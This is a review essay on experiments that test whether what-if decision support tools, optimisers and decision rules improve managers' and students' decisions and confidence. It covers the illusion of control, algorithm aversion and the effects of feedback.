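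In the first problem, ABB Electric had to choose 20 of its 88 customers for extra marketing. Some pairs had a model that estimated how likely each customer was to buy from ABB and each of its three rivals, but did not recommend which customers to choose. The pairs with the model chose customers worth an estimated $5.1 million in additional sales on average, compared with $3.2 million for the pairs without it.

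That 57% gain is less impressive compared with the company's old policy of choosing the 20 largest customers, which would have brought in $4.9 million. On average, pairs with the model barely beat this policy, and pairs without the model did much worse than the policy. All the pairs had read about targeting customers who were undecided between suppliers. Presumably the pairs without the model tried to do this but could not tell which customers were undecided.

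In the second problem, the drug company Syntex had to decide how many sales representatives to employ and how to divide them among seven products. This time the software was an optimiser, which recommended an allocation and projected the profit from it.

The pairs with the optimiser reached an average projected profit of $267.6 million, compared with $252.9 million for those without it. Management's existing plan would have made $241.1 million and the best possible plan $276.4 million, so the pairs with the optimiser achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement and those without it about a third. The pairs with the optimiser added 270 representatives on average, while the best plan added 315, so they did not simply adopt the optimiser's answer.

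The researchers scored the Syntex plans with the same sales curves that the optimiser used, which is a weakness because the software was maximising the quantity that determined the score. Lilien and colleagues answer that Syntex's actual results over the next three years closely matched the curves, and that they adjusted the ABB score to fit the gains ABB really made. This is a good defence for these two companies. At a company with a bad model, the same behaviour could lead to poor market results even if it looked just as good in the software.

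The students also rated their satisfaction with each decision, on a scale that included confidence that it would work out well. In the ABB problem, those with the model were not significantly more satisfied than the others and found the software no more useful. In the Syntex problem, they were more satisfied (3.39 out of 5, compared with 2.91) and rated the software more useful.

Outside experts did no better at recognising the improvement. Three senior academics who knew the subject rated the recommendations without knowing which pairs had used a model. In both problems, their ratings did not differ significantly between pairs who had used a model and pairs who had not. The best predictor of a high rating was the length of the written justification.

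In the ABB experiment, decisions improved but people's opinion of them did not, which is the reverse of the illusion of control. The MARKSTRAT students showed the same pattern. These people weren't necessarily underconfident. If they would have been overconfident without a tool, then a tool that improved their decisions without changing their confidence also improved their calibration. Neither experiment can show whether this happened, because the researchers measured confidence by agreement with general statements, which can't be compared with a rate of success. But together with the factory managers who overrated their tool, these experiments do show that people can either overestimate or underestimate how much a tool improves their decisions.

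### Reading the null results

Several experiments found no benefit, and three of them are often cited as evidence against decision support. Goslar, Green and Hughes gave 43 sales and marketing staff a loosely defined marketing problem. Access to a DSS had no significant effect on their performance or confidence. But according to Affisco and Chanin, the staff did not operate the software themselves. They told trained intermediaries what they wanted, and the intermediaries built it in IFPS. The experiment was therefore a poor test of what-if analysis, whose main attraction is that users can try an idea and see the result at once. The researchers also split the staff into six groups of only about seven people each.

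Aldag and Power gave people a strategic management problem. Three raters judged the solutions and found no improvement among people who had a DSS. But in Lilien and colleagues' experiment, expert raters missed differences that were large by the companies' own figures, so equal ratings are weak evidence that decisions were equally good.

The third experiment may not belong on the list. Nadj and colleagues cite it as showing no statistically significant effect on performance, but Fripp's *How effective are models?* (1985) reports that managers in a business game used the available models extensively and that the effects were "advantageous in a number of ways". Both accounts could be right if the models improved some measures and not others.

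Two reviews of the early experiments give quite different impressions. Kottemann and Remus (1987), in *Evidence and principles of functional and dysfunctional DSS*, concluded that the systems had made decisions more effective in disappointingly few cases, and looked for reasons in psychology and in how organisations really make decisions. A year later, Sharda and colleagues reviewed eleven studies, of which six showed better performance with a DSS, four showed no difference and one showed worse.

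Not every experiment showed a gain, but six out of eleven is hard to explain if the software never helps. At the usual 5% threshold, a tool with no effect would produce a significant gain in about one experiment in forty, so six gains would take about 240 experiments. Researchers probably left some failures unpublished, but hardly that many. However, the count covers many kinds of systems and doesn't show how large the gains were.

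Results from real companies are favourable too. Fudge and Lodish reported in 1977 that air cargo salespeople at United Airlines who planned their work with a decision calculus tool had 8% higher sales after six months. At ABB, sales rose by 18% and 12% in the two districts that used the customer model and fell by 10% in the territory that did not. But companies seldom publicise failed models, and the work at ABB and Syntex became well known partly because it won a prize.

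The main experiments compare as follows.

| Experiment | Task | Tool | Comparison | Decision quality | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharda and colleagues | Running a company for eight weeks | Financial model | Class without the model | Higher earnings | No significant difference |
| Affisco and Chanin, second attempt | Running a company for two simulated years | Two production spreadsheets | Teams without the tool | Some gain, in the second year only | No sound comparison |
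| Chakravarti and colleagues | Advertising, with carry-over | Decision calculus model | Decisions before using the model | Worse | Not measured |
| McIntyre | Advertising, without carry-over | Decision calculus model | People without the model | Higher and steadier profit | Higher |
| Van Bruggen and colleagues | Managing two brands | What-if simulator | Students without the tool | Higher market share, especially with the accurate tool | No significant difference |
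| Nadj and colleagues | Planning bicycle production | What-if chart of parts | Same students without the chart | Fewer errors | Not measured |
| Lilien and colleagues, ABB | Choosing customers | Estimates of buying behaviour | Excel only | Higher sales | No significant difference in satisfaction |
| Lilien and colleagues, Syntex | Sizing and dividing a sales force | Optimiser | Excel only | Higher profit | Higher satisfaction |
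| Goslar and colleagues | Marketing case | IFPS, through intermediaries | People without the DSS | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Aldag and Power | Strategy case | DSS | People without the DSS | No difference in ratings | Limited sign of better attitudes |

Of these results, only those of Aldag and Power's experiment show any sign that confidence rose without decisions improving, as the sceptics feared, and that sign is faint. In the two cases where confidence or satisfaction definitely rose, decisions also improved.

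### Exploration or recommendation?

A what-if tool might improve decisions because people explore more with it, or because its model contains knowledge that they lack. The MARKSTRAT experiment favours the second explanation. The tools did not recommend a plan, so people can gain from free exploration, but the amount of exploration does not explain how much they gained. Van Bruggen and colleagues counted the simulations each student ran. In the first period, students with the accurate tool averaged about 15 and those with the inaccurate one about 20, a difference that was not significant. Yet the students with the accurate tool already had the larger market share, 23.1% compared with 21.0%.

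Other results support the same conclusion. The experienced managers ran fewer simulations than the students but gained as much. In both of Lilien and colleagues' problems, the pairs with a model reported considering no more alternatives than the pairs without one. Lilien and colleagues cite Todd and Benbasat, who found in 1992 that people with a decision aid did not use more information than people without one and seemed to use the aid partly to save effort.

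This may explain why the factory tool had so little effect. Davis and Kottemann's managers had the same basic information in both rounds, so the tool mostly spared them arithmetic. The MARKSTRAT tool, by contrast, predicted how customers would respond to a plan, which students without it had to guess. Someone may need to ask such a model only one question to learn something about the market, such as that a price cut will barely raise sales.

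How much a recommendation adds is less certain. Lilien and colleagues estimated that the ABB model, which made no recommendation, had about the same overall effect on decision quality as the Syntex optimiser. Only the optimiser's users also thought more highly of their decisions, but the two tools dealt with different problems, which could explain that difference. Lilien and colleagues called for tests of a single system with and without feedback on the likely results.

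Other researchers have found gains from added guidance. In an experiment by Cats-Baril and Huber, students who followed a set of heuristics, or guiding procedures, did better at drawing up career plans. The heuristics helped as much on paper as on a computer, so the benefit came from the procedure.

Forgionne and Kohli (2000), in *Management Support System Effectiveness*, describe their earlier experiments with a simulated hospital. Clinicians and administrators generally made better decisions with a system that added expert advice and better access to information than with a basic DSS. Forgionne and Kohli then designed a similar comparison for business students. For 90 minutes, the students could enter prices, budgets and forecasts into the basic system as often as they liked and see the resulting profit. All the students used this system first and the fuller one a week later. The students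 had practised for most of a semester beforehand, which reduces the effect of learning between sessions, but because the order was fixed, any remaining benefit of practice favours the fuller system.

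## Why using a what-if tool might make people more confident

What-if tools did not make people more confident in every experiment, and any explanation of the effect has to allow for that. Someone using such a tool enters plans, reads the predicted results and often spends longer on the decision than someone working without it. Any of these differences could affect confidence, so simply comparing people with and without the tool can't show which one matters.

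Langer argued that people who take a more active part in a game of skill have more control over the result, so people who take a more active part in a game of chance should wrongly feel that they do too. Davis and colleagues applied this idea to planning. Typing in scenarios is hands-on work, and the effort may feel like control over the factory itself. They also cite an experiment by Langer and Roth (1975), in which active involvement in a chance task increased people's sense of control.

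Davis and colleagues also suggested that managers might become more confident because the simulated results make success easier to imagine. They call this the imaginability of outcomes. People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it, as Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973. A manager who has seen several plans succeed in simulation can picture success in some detail. A manager working unaided has seen no simulated results, and one who follows a decision rule has seen only one.

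A more charitable explanation is that most people have learned that comparing alternatives tends to help, and they assume it helped this time too. The review by Sharda and colleagues gives some support to the general belief, so the assumption is reasonable for someone with no other evidence, though it can still be wrong in a particular factory.

### Typing without seeing, and seeing without typing

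In 1996 Davis and colleagues proposed an experiment to separate the effect of typing inputs from the effect of seeing the model's predictions. Everyone would start with a model and its predicted result for one basic plan, then receive the inputs for ten more scenarios. Four groups would differ in whether they typed these inputs into the computer or only read them, and in whether they saw the resulting predictions (a 2×2 design).

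| Types in the scenarios? | Sees their results? | Possible source of extra confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither |
| No | Yes | Imaginability |
| Yes | No | Active involvement |
| Yes | Yes | Both |

Participants would then rate their confidence, how involved they had felt and how easily they could imagine a successful outcome. If involvement matters, people who type should be more confident than people who read, even if they never see a result. Seeing results should raise confidence, even without typing, if imaginability matters.

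The planned sample was at least 60 people, about 15 in each group. Comparing 30 typists with 30 readers gives only about an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so a null result would have been only weak evidence that the two did not differ.

The design also leaves out choosing which values to try, which is part of what makes what-if analysis involving. A baker who decides to try 115 loaves is doing more than someone who copies "115" from a list. If typing had made no difference, a defender of the theory could have blamed this lack of choice. People who see ten results also learn something about how the model behaves, so some of their extra confidence might be justified. The proposal included no measure of decision quality that could settle this.

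Davis and colleagues planned to run the experiment with business students that summer. No published results seem to exist, and it is unclear whether the experiment took place. Two of the researchers later returned to decision support with new colleagues, but their paper, *Understanding Decision-Support Effectiveness* (Kottemann, Boyer-Wright and colleagues, 2009), used a computer simulation. The question of typing versus seeing is still open thirty years after the proposal.

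Research in other settings gives only uncertain support to the idea that imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier. Newby-Clark, Ross and Buehler call the evidence "equivocal". In an experiment by Byram (1997), people made either an optimistic or a pessimistic prediction before estimating when they would finish a task. The idea implies that the optimistic group should have given earlier dates, but the exercise had no effect on the estimates. On the other hand, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found in one experiment that people became less overconfident when they listed reasons both for and against their favoured answer.

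A what-if tool also shows failures. If imaginability works as Davis and colleagues suppose, a manager who has just seen six simulated plans run over budget should become less confident. Showing mostly good scenarios to one group and mostly bad ones to another would test this more directly than the 1996 design did.

### Building the model and wanting to think less

*Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control* (Kahai, Solieri and Felo, 1998) comes closest to testing active involvement with real decision software. In its laboratory experiment, people had higher expectations of success when they took an active part in building a model and entering its data. *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids* (Solomon, 2015) describes this as helping to build the statistical model that a decision aid used for its forecasts.

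Expectations also rose when people were familiar with the model and the decision, and when the wording of the problem encouraged the formally correct answer. Suppose the bakery's spreadsheet favours 100 loaves over 130, and the owner has described the problem as one of bread going to waste. That description also favours 100 loaves, which can feel like confirmation, although it contains no information about how many customers will come.

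These differences in expectations came with no difference in performance. This study is better evidence for the theory's claim about confidence than the experiment with the 45 managers, because Kahai and colleagues measured expectations of success rather than perceived usefulness.

People with higher expectations were also more satisfied, in a better mood and less inclined to think further before making the final decision. This could be how overconfidence leads to worse decisions, since someone who stops early may miss a much better plan. But the experimenters varied people's involvement, not their expectations, so it is uncertain whether high expectations made people want to stop. People who were tired of the task may instead have persuaded themselves that their answer was good enough.

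High expectations were more strongly associated with wanting to refine the existing model than with wanting to build another. That may be sensible if the model is sound, but if it rests on a bad guess, refining it can make things worse by adding detail to a formula that needs replacing. The marketer with the home-made "impression" formula may have been in this position.

The experiment still doesn't show whether typing in data is enough to make people more confident, because its active participants also built a model, which teaches people what is in it. Their extra confidence could come from the labour, from knowing how the model works, or from a belief that models built with care are usually good.

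### The trouble with lottery tickets

The main challenge to the theory concerns its origins in gambling. In Langer's lottery studies, people who chose their own ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who were handed one. Langer took this as a sign that they thought their ticket was more likely to win.

In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people's reluctance to give up a ticket they picked need not come from a mistake about the odds. Someone who picks the ticket with a favourite player may like it more. They may also expect to feel worse if they give up a ticket they picked and it wins.

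The three researchers had expected the effect of choice to be robust. They then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people, registering their plans in advance, and found almost no sign of it. In one lottery, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random. They rated how likely they felt they were to win on a nine-point scale, and choosers averaged 5.49 while the others averaged 5.45. The 95% confidence interval rules out choice raising the average rating by more than about a sixth of a standard deviation. In another lottery, people could bet up to 50 cents on their number, and both groups bet an average of 21 cents.

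The researchers also checked whether the null result came from too crude a measure. When all six numbers had the same 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so that choosing well improved the odds, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20. The bets were therefore sensitive enough to show an effect when people had real control.

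In four experiments that asked people to state their chances as a percentage, those who made a choice seemed more optimistic than those who didn't. With three identical boxes, one of which held a dollar, choosers gave their box a 35.6% chance on average, and non-choosers gave theirs 32.1%. But most people gave the correct answer, one in three. The gap came from a minority who believed that some boxes were luckier than others.

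Those beliefs can produce a gap even if choosing doesn't change anyone's estimates. Suppose a quarter of people each believe that one of the three boxes has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each, though they don't all favor the same box. Everyone else gives each box a third. When people choose, the believers take their favored box and rate it at 50%, so the average rating across the whole group is 37.5%. When the experimenter hands out boxes at random, the believers get their favored box only a third of the time, and the average is 33.3%.

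To test this, Klusowski's team asked some people in two experiments to estimate each box's chance of winning before they chose or received one. In the two experiments, 33% and 26% of these people gave the boxes unequal chances, even though the instructions said the chances were equal. On average, people gave the box they thought most likely to win a 39.9% chance before the choice and 38.4% after it in one experiment, and 38.0% and 37.3% in the other. Choosing therefore revealed mistaken beliefs that people already held, without creating or strengthening them.

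### How far the challenge reaches

A defender of the theory can reply that operating a model involves much more than picking a number. The what-if user works at the problem for some time, gets to know the model and sees a result after each attempt. In the simulated factory, the managers set the workforce and production themselves both with the tool and without it, so the two rounds did not differ in whether they had a choice. The tool could still affect confidence even if choice does not.

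Klusowski's team accept part of this reply. They tested only choice, and they say that competition, familiarity or active involvement might still cause an illusion. But the fact that their 17 experiments didn't test involvement doesn't show that involvement raises confidence more than it should. The most direct evidence that it does is Kahai and colleagues' experiment, which needs repeating, particularly now that another well-known part of the same theory has fared so badly in large samples.

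Their criticism of Langer's measure also applies to planning. A manager who has spent an hour on a production plan may refuse to swap it for a colleague's out of pride, or because being wrong to abandon it would hurt more than being wrong to keep it. The refusal is evidence of overconfidence only if the manager also overestimates the plan's chance of success. Klusowski's team cite a 2009 gambling study by Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens whose title makes the same distinction, attributing increased risk taking to active involvement and "not illusory control".

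Games of pure chance also bias the average estimate of control upward, because a person with no control can only err by overestimating it. Solomon describes experiments by Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) that varied people's actual control from none to complete. People with little control overestimated it, people with a lot underestimated it, and perceived control was only mildly related to actual control.

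Planning falls somewhere between those extremes. If people judge a tool's benefit as imprecisely as they judge their own control, they will tend to overrate a tool that helps little and underrate one that helps a lot. That would fit both the factory managers and the ABB students who failed to notice that their model had helped. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments measured opinions differently and nobody has tested a range of tools on one scale.

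### Following advice without expecting more from it

Solomon ran experiments on decision aids that make a recommendation and let the user adjust how the aid works. In one, 168 people predicted the scores of twelve real baseball games with help from what they thought was a statistical simulator. Forty-nine could choose which of 27 statistics, such as home runs, the simulator should emphasise in each game. Solomon gave each of the other 119 the settings of someone in the first group who had similar opinions about baseball statistics.

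The settings actually had no effect on the recommendations. Solomon had fixed these in advance, and everyone got the same ones, so any difference in how people responded could not have come from better or worse advice. The simulator gave the exact final score for eight games and picked the wrong winner for four.

The people who had adjusted the simulator followed its choice of winner more often, by about seven percentage points after allowing for other factors. They did so whether the advice was good or bad, which Solomon calls customisation bias. They also rated their control over the simulator's accuracy 2.3 points higher on a seven-point scale. But the groups' expectations did not differ significantly when Solomon asked, before each recommendation, how well the simulator would do, how many points its prediction would earn and how likely it was to pick the right winner.

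So these people felt more in control and relied more on the advice, but they did not have the higher expectation of success that defines the illusion of control. Solomon suggests that they may have valued the recommendation because they had helped to make it, or that adjusting the settings may have left them too tired to examine it closely. However, the experiment measured how well people expected the simulator to perform, not how confident they were in their own final predictions. That confidence could have risen even if their ratings of the simulator did not.

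Customisers earned no more points overall than the other participants. They were slightly more likely to accept a bad recommendation, while the others were slightly more likely to reject a good one. The comparison was not quite randomised, because Solomon had to run the customising group first to copy its settings, but the groups looked similar in age, sex and attitudes to automation.

A later experiment used software that did respond to its settings. People had to choose exercise activities to fit ten sets of preferences that Solomon assigned, such as something fun with little strain on the heart. They earned more money for a closer match. Some set the level and priority of each attribute themselves and got a list of five suggestions. Others got lists that earlier participants had generated for the same preferences, so the quality was about equal. People who chose their own settings were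 again more likely to pick something from their list, but none of the groups with software chose better than people who worked unaided.

Another group saw both kinds of list at once. When they chose an activity that appeared on only one of the lists, it came from their own list 79% of the time. As with the lucky boxes, some of this apparently strong bias may have an innocent explanation. Someone who cares most about fun will tell the software so, get a list of fun activities and choose one that they might have chosen without the list. The baseball experiment avoids this problem because the settings didn't affect the advice.

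Solomon argues that the exercise results count against the illusion of control because the illusion appears only where people have little real control. But Langer's definition also covers a skilled planner who has real influence and still expects too much. A better argument against the illusion is that expectations did not change in the baseball game. Neither experiment fully captures what-if analysis. In the exercise task, people could request only one list per round, so they could not change a setting and compare the results.

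### Ratings, frequencies and percentages

How confident people say they are also depends on how researchers ask. In the asset management experiment by Melone and colleagues, rating scales inflated confidence more than frequency questions did, probably because a rating has no fixed meaning. Someone can strongly agree that they are confident in a plan without committing to any rate of success. Asking how often a plan would work makes people think of a series of cases, including the ones that went badly, and the participants had a growing record of such cases to think about.

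Yet in Klusowski's experiments, the more precise question produced the apparent illusion. In one experiment, when participants had to enter percentages, 16.7% of choosers gave their own box a better chance than the others, compared with 10.3% of non-choosers. When they only had to say whether their box was more likely, equally likely or less likely to win, the figures were 5.1% and 7.0%, which was not a significant difference. Participants may have expressed more mistaken beliefs when entering three percentages because many combinations are wrong and only one is right.

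The two findings are compatible, because Melone and colleagues described how inflated confidence was in general, while Klusowski's team compared groups. Together they mean that no format is safest for every purpose. A rating scale could make everyone look more overconfident than they are while hiding a difference between people with a tool and people without one.

The asset management experiment also fits poorly with the active involvement explanation. The best and worst quarters of the tool's users showed extra confidence, but the group as a whole did not. If using the tool raised confidence directly, the people in the middle should have become more confident too. They may have used it less, since its use was optional, and counting the scenarios each person tried would help to settle this.

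### Confidence from ordinary sources

Some overconfidence may have little to do with the tool. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, trace it to how people interpret information while deciding. People tend to read each new piece as favouring whichever option is already ahead, which leaves them too sure of their final choice. A baker who leans towards 130 loaves might dwell on a prediction of 390 and dismiss a prediction of 90 as an unusual day. A what-if tool would give the baker more results to misread, but the same thing can happen without one.

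People also have opinions about software before they use a what-if tool. In Solomon's experiments, those who generally trusted automated aids expected more from the baseball simulator and were more likely to accept the exercise suggestions. In van Bruggen and colleagues' marketing project, people's earlier opinions also affected how useful they found the tools. Both findings fit the charitable explanation that people assume analysis has helped because they already think it usually does.

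Researchers could test whether using the tool strengthens the belief that it helps by asking some people before they use it, as Klusowski's team did. In the factory, a separate group of managers could have read a description of the tool and said whether it would help. If about as many had said yes as among the managers who used it, typing in values and seeing the results would have added little to the belief.

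A statistical effect can also raise expectations, even if the user's only mistake is to believe the model's predictions. Suppose that ten different plans for the bakery would each earn 250 a day, but the spreadsheet's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 30. The highest of the ten predictions will be about 296 on average. With forty plans, it will be about 315. A baker who believes the highest prediction and picks that plan will usually be disappointed, and more so after comparing more plans. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

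Errors in a real spreadsheet are often correlated, because the same wrong assumption affects every scenario, and that would shrink the effect. The effect probably mattered little in the factory, where the tool calculated the costs correctly. It should have mattered more for the MARKSTRAT students with the inaccurate tool, who ran many simulations. But they were no more confident than students without a tool, perhaps because they had learned not to fully trust the predictions.

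## Whether feedback and guidance correct the misjudgement

If people overrate what-if analysis because they never see what a better method would have achieved, showing them that result should help. In the first factory experiment, seeing the full comparison of their two rounds changed few managers' minds about the tool. But both rounds used the managers' own planning, and the results differed little on average. In the second experiment of their 1994 paper, Davis and Kottemann compared the what-if tool with a decision rule that was far better than the participants' own planning, and told some participants how good the rule was.

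### A rule worth six million dollars

Fifty-two MBA students ran the simulated factory with a what-if tool. They also had the advice of a simple rule, which has two steps:

- production = 0.5 × first coming demand + 0.3 × second + 0.2 × third − inventory + 320
- workforce = production ÷ 5.67

The first step averages the next three periods' demand, giving most weight to the nearest, so the factory starts preparing for a change before it arrives. Subtracting the inventory and adding 320 brings the stock back towards its best level. The second step sets the workforce at exactly the number needed to make the resulting amount without overtime or idle time.

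Suppose the factory has 320 units in stock and 600 workers. Demand is 3,400 units a period but will rise to 3,700 in the third period and stay there. The rule raises the workforce to 610, then 616, 626 and 653, building up stock early so that the hiring can be gradual. The change costs about $62,000. A manager who waited and hired all 53 extra workers when demand rose would pay about $180,000.

The students' costs averaged $6.60 million. Following the rule throughout would have cost $0.47 million, or one fourteenth as much.

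Davis and Kottemann also varied what the students knew about the rule, in a 2×2 design. Some received feedback on the results the rule would have produced, and some heard that it had beaten 90% of their peers. The feedback improved the students' beliefs about the rule, moving the average from 2.1 to 1.5 on a scale where 1 is the most favourable answer. But neither the feedback nor the claim about their peers significantly changed how much the students used the rule or how much they spent.

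Those two null results are weak evidence of no effect. With about 26 students on each side of a comparison, the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a moderate increase in use. The students came to think more highly of the rule, but the feedback clearly did not produce the wholesale switch to it that a gap of six million dollars would seem to justify.

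### The cost of switching late

Davis and Kottemann described two types of player, "trackers" and "myopics". Trackers adjusted production and staffing to follow upcoming demand, as the rule does. Myopics aimed for the lowest immediate cost and dealt with later periods when they came. Myopic play would also explain why the what-if users in Kottemann and Remus's experiment did well at first and badly later.

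Suppose myopic play has left the factory of 525 workers with only 14 units in stock, and the next three demands are 3,419, 3,572 and 3,581. Their weighted average is 3,497, so the rule sets production at 3,497 − 14 + 320 = 3,803 units, which takes about 671 workers. Hiring 146 people at once costs about $1.37 million.

A student who tries this advice in the what-if tool can compare that figure with the $114,000 that slow hiring costs in the same period. The advice looks absurd, and in this position it is bad. Of the 146 new workers, 54 are hired only to rebuild the stock. They add about $820,000 to the cost of hiring, to end a shortage that costs less than $2,000 a period. If demand then stays at 3,581, following the rule means laying off 54 workers in the next period, which costs another $186,000. Over three periods, following the rule costs about $1.57 million, more than five times as much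 as the fast hiring plan.

The rule's total cost of $0.47 million is for a factory that followed it from the start. Switching the understaffed factory to the rule would cost nearly three times that in the first period alone. A student who believes the feedback but still won't switch halfway through may therefore be reasoning correctly. Such a student needs advice on how to catch up in steps, which this rule doesn't give.

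The cost of switching to the rule can't explain why students neglected it at the beginning. Following it must have been cheap then, because using it for the whole run would have cost so little. How much of the later neglect the switching cost explains depends on how many students had fallen this far behind.

### Reluctance to follow a formula

Davis and Kottemann saw the students' failure to use the rule as further evidence that what-if analysis creates an illusion of control. But every student in the experiment had the what-if tool. Without a group that had only the rule, the experiment can't show whether the tool kept students from using the rule or whether they would have ignored it anyway.

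Davis and Kottemann (1995) observe in *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task* that rules capable of improving decisions in a range of tasks had been available for many years, but decision makers had "stubbornly resisted" them. Resistance that broad is unlikely to come from what-if tools alone. The researchers then used another simulated production task to look for factors that might encourage people to use such rules.

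Pride may be part of the reason people reject guidance. Huguenard and Ballou (2001), citing the companion factory experiment of 1994, write in *You May Feel Better Off Than You Are* that highly motivated people tend to reject a rule because they expect to do better themselves. Later researchers call a general distrust of automated advice "algorithm aversion". According to the working paper *Impact of the Decoy Effect on Algorithm Aversion*, many people trust their own predictions over an algorithm's even when there is clear evidence that the algorithm does better in the long run.

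Sometimes people neglect a rule because it is hard to apply. *Human Behavior in Project Portfolio Selection* describes experiments in which people chose a set of projects. Their choices partly followed one simple rule, but limited mental capacity kept them from applying it fully. Basic decision support made them follow the rule more closely and perform better. Difficulty is less likely to explain the students' behaviour in the factory, because they already had the rule's advice.

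In *Do people willfully ignore decision support?*, Momsen, Bachler and colleagues report a recent experiment on how people treat free advice in a different planning task. Participants, most of them students, chose which of ten customer orders to produce on a machine that could make 100 units. Each order had its own size and revenue, and there was a penalty for rejecting it. The screen showed the total quantity, revenue and penalties for the selected orders, so participants could try out and compare different lists, much as in what-if analysis. A free decision aid recommended a list, but participants had to click on a symbol to see it.

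One group of 203 people could open the aid from the start, and 55 of them (27%) made their first decision without it. A second group of 218 heard about the aid only after making a first choice, and 33 of them (15%) left it closed. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if people refused advice to avoid learning that their first choice was poor. *Do People Willfully Ignore Decision Support?* concludes that people did not wilfully ignore support that might suggest revising their choice. The second group may have been readier for help because they had already struggled with the problem.

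The best possible list paid €5.60. In the second group, first decisions averaged €3.09. People who then opened the aid averaged €4.65 on their second decision, while those who didn't open it averaged €2.07. Those who didn't open it were either weaker planners from the start or made their lists worse by revising them. The average for those who opened the aid was still below €5.60, so some of them didn't copy the recommended list.

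Most people in this experiment took the computer's advice, even though they could explore alternatives by hand on their screen. This is evidence against the idea that what-if exploration alone makes people neglect a recommendation. But the advice was easier to accept than the factory rule because there was only one problem to solve, the aid displayed the score its list would earn, and no earlier mistake had made the advice expensive to follow.

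People can also leave an aid closed without misjudging its quality. In a second experiment by Momsen and colleagues, each participant's choice also affected another person's pay, and there were two aids, one for each person's interests. When the participant's own aid was hidden, 44 of 119 participants left it closed. They earned less than those who opened it (€2.31 against €4.19), and the other person earned more (€1.94 against €0.99). The researchers suggest that these participants were avoiding information that could tempt them to be selfish. The raw figures don't establish this motive, since about half of another group left the other person's aid closed when that one was hidden.

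The factory experiment needs a comparison that nobody seems to have run. From the first period, one group would have only the rule, and the other would have both the rule and the what-if tool. If the second group followed the rule less often, the tool would be the cause.

### Letting the software lead

Another approach is to give people less freedom in how they explore a model. Dos Santos and Bariff (1988), in *A Study of User Interface Aids for Model-Oriented Decision Support Systems*, questioned the common belief that more flexible software is more helpful. In a laboratory experiment, 46 business undergraduates used a model to work out a strategy. Some decided for themselves how to manipulate the model, while the system guided others through a more structured sequence. The guided students performed significantly better.

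Displaying each result as a change from the previous one also helped. When the baker with 100 customers goes from 100 loaves to 130, an ordinary spreadsheet replaces a profit of 300 with one of 240. An incremental display would show −60, so the baker wouldn't have to remember the last figure and would be less likely to mistake the drop for a good result. The experiment needs repeating because it had only 46 students and made several comparisons. Still, it suggests that the gains from a what-if tool depend partly on who chooses the next question, and most spreadsheets leave that choice entirely to the user.

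Guidance can also extend to the decision itself. Mark Silver, who studied how software steers its users, used the term "decisional guidance" for features that enlighten or sway people as they make a decision. Huguenard and Ballou compared one such feature with cognitive feedback, information about how well a person is carrying out a strategy. Their 123 students ran a simulated post office, assigning mail to five sorting machines so that as few trays as possible missed their deadlines. They had 15 minutes to sort 1,008 trays, and each student did the task three times.

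All the students had learned a decision rule for choosing the next batch. For one group, the software turned the icon of the recommended batch green. After each choice, a second group saw a percentage showing how well the choice fitted the rule, along with a chart of their earlier percentages. The third group had neither feature. Everyone could see a running count of missed trays.

| Support | Trays missed, on average | Satisfaction (1 to 7) |
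|---|---|---|
| Recommendation before each choice | 72.6 | 5.25 |
| Percentage fit after each choice | 98.9 | 5.08 |
| Neither | 98.4 | 4.48 |

The recommendation cut the number of missed trays by about a quarter. The percentage made no difference to performance but raised satisfaction almost as much as the recommendation did. Students could see from the percentage that a choice had been poor only after they had made it, and they still had to work out the next one themselves while more mail arrived.

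Huguenard and Ballou had predicted the extra satisfaction. They suggest that the percentages made students feel more involved in the task, though they didn't test this. The result looks like the illusion found in the first factory experiment, but their scale mixed satisfaction with usefulness. A student could enjoy knowing how well they were following the rule without believing that it saved any mail. Each student also used only one version of the software, so none could see that the green icons worked better.

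The mail sorters presumably followed at least some of the green icons, since they did better than the others, while the MBA students largely ignored their rule. Time pressure may explain part of the difference, because people most welcome a recommendation when they have no time to think. The sorters had also learned the rule before they started, and a bad choice lost them a few trays but did not make it ruinous to follow the next recommendation.

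### Learning how the model works

A recommendation may stop helping once the user can no longer see it, unless the user has learned from it. Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2006), in *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems*, tested what makes the learning last. MBA students played the manager of a charity's direct mail campaign and had to decide which of 200,000 past donors to write to. A letter cost $2 and a successful one brought in $20, so it was worth writing only to people with at least a 10% chance of giving.

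Each student rated the attractiveness of 20 sample donors from 0 to 100, knowing their age and how recently, how often and how generously they had given. The software estimated from the ratings how much weight the student put on each factor. It applied those weights to the whole database and predicted the campaign's revenue. The students could change their ratings and see a new prediction, ten times in all.

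The control group saw only the predicted revenue, so in effect it had a plain what-if tool. A second group also saw the highest revenue anyone could get from the database, which the researchers call upside potential. A third group received corrective feedback, for example that its members were greatly overestimating the importance of how often a donor gave. The fourth group received both.

After the ten trials, the students rated the same donors for a campaign that affected their pay. They then rated 20 new donors without the software's help. The best possible result in each campaign was about $100,000.

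| Feedback beyond predicted revenue | Result with familiar donors | Result with new donors, no software |
|---|---|---|
| None | $76,328 | $61,583 |
| Upside potential | $77,860 | $62,301 |
| Corrective | $84,226 | $62,778 |
| Both | $85,118 | $76,402 |

The control group's results are discouraging for what-if analysis as a way of learning. After trying ten sets of ratings on a good model, these students understood the donors about as well as before, measured by how close their weights came to the true ones. They saw whether each new set did better or worse, but they changed up to 20 ratings at a time, which makes it hard to tell which change was responsible.

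Corrective feedback alone helped only while it was available. Students who received only this feedback did well with the familiar donors but little better than the control group with the new ones. Students who received both kinds of feedback kept much more of their advantage. Over the two campaigns combined, they earned significantly more than each of the other groups.

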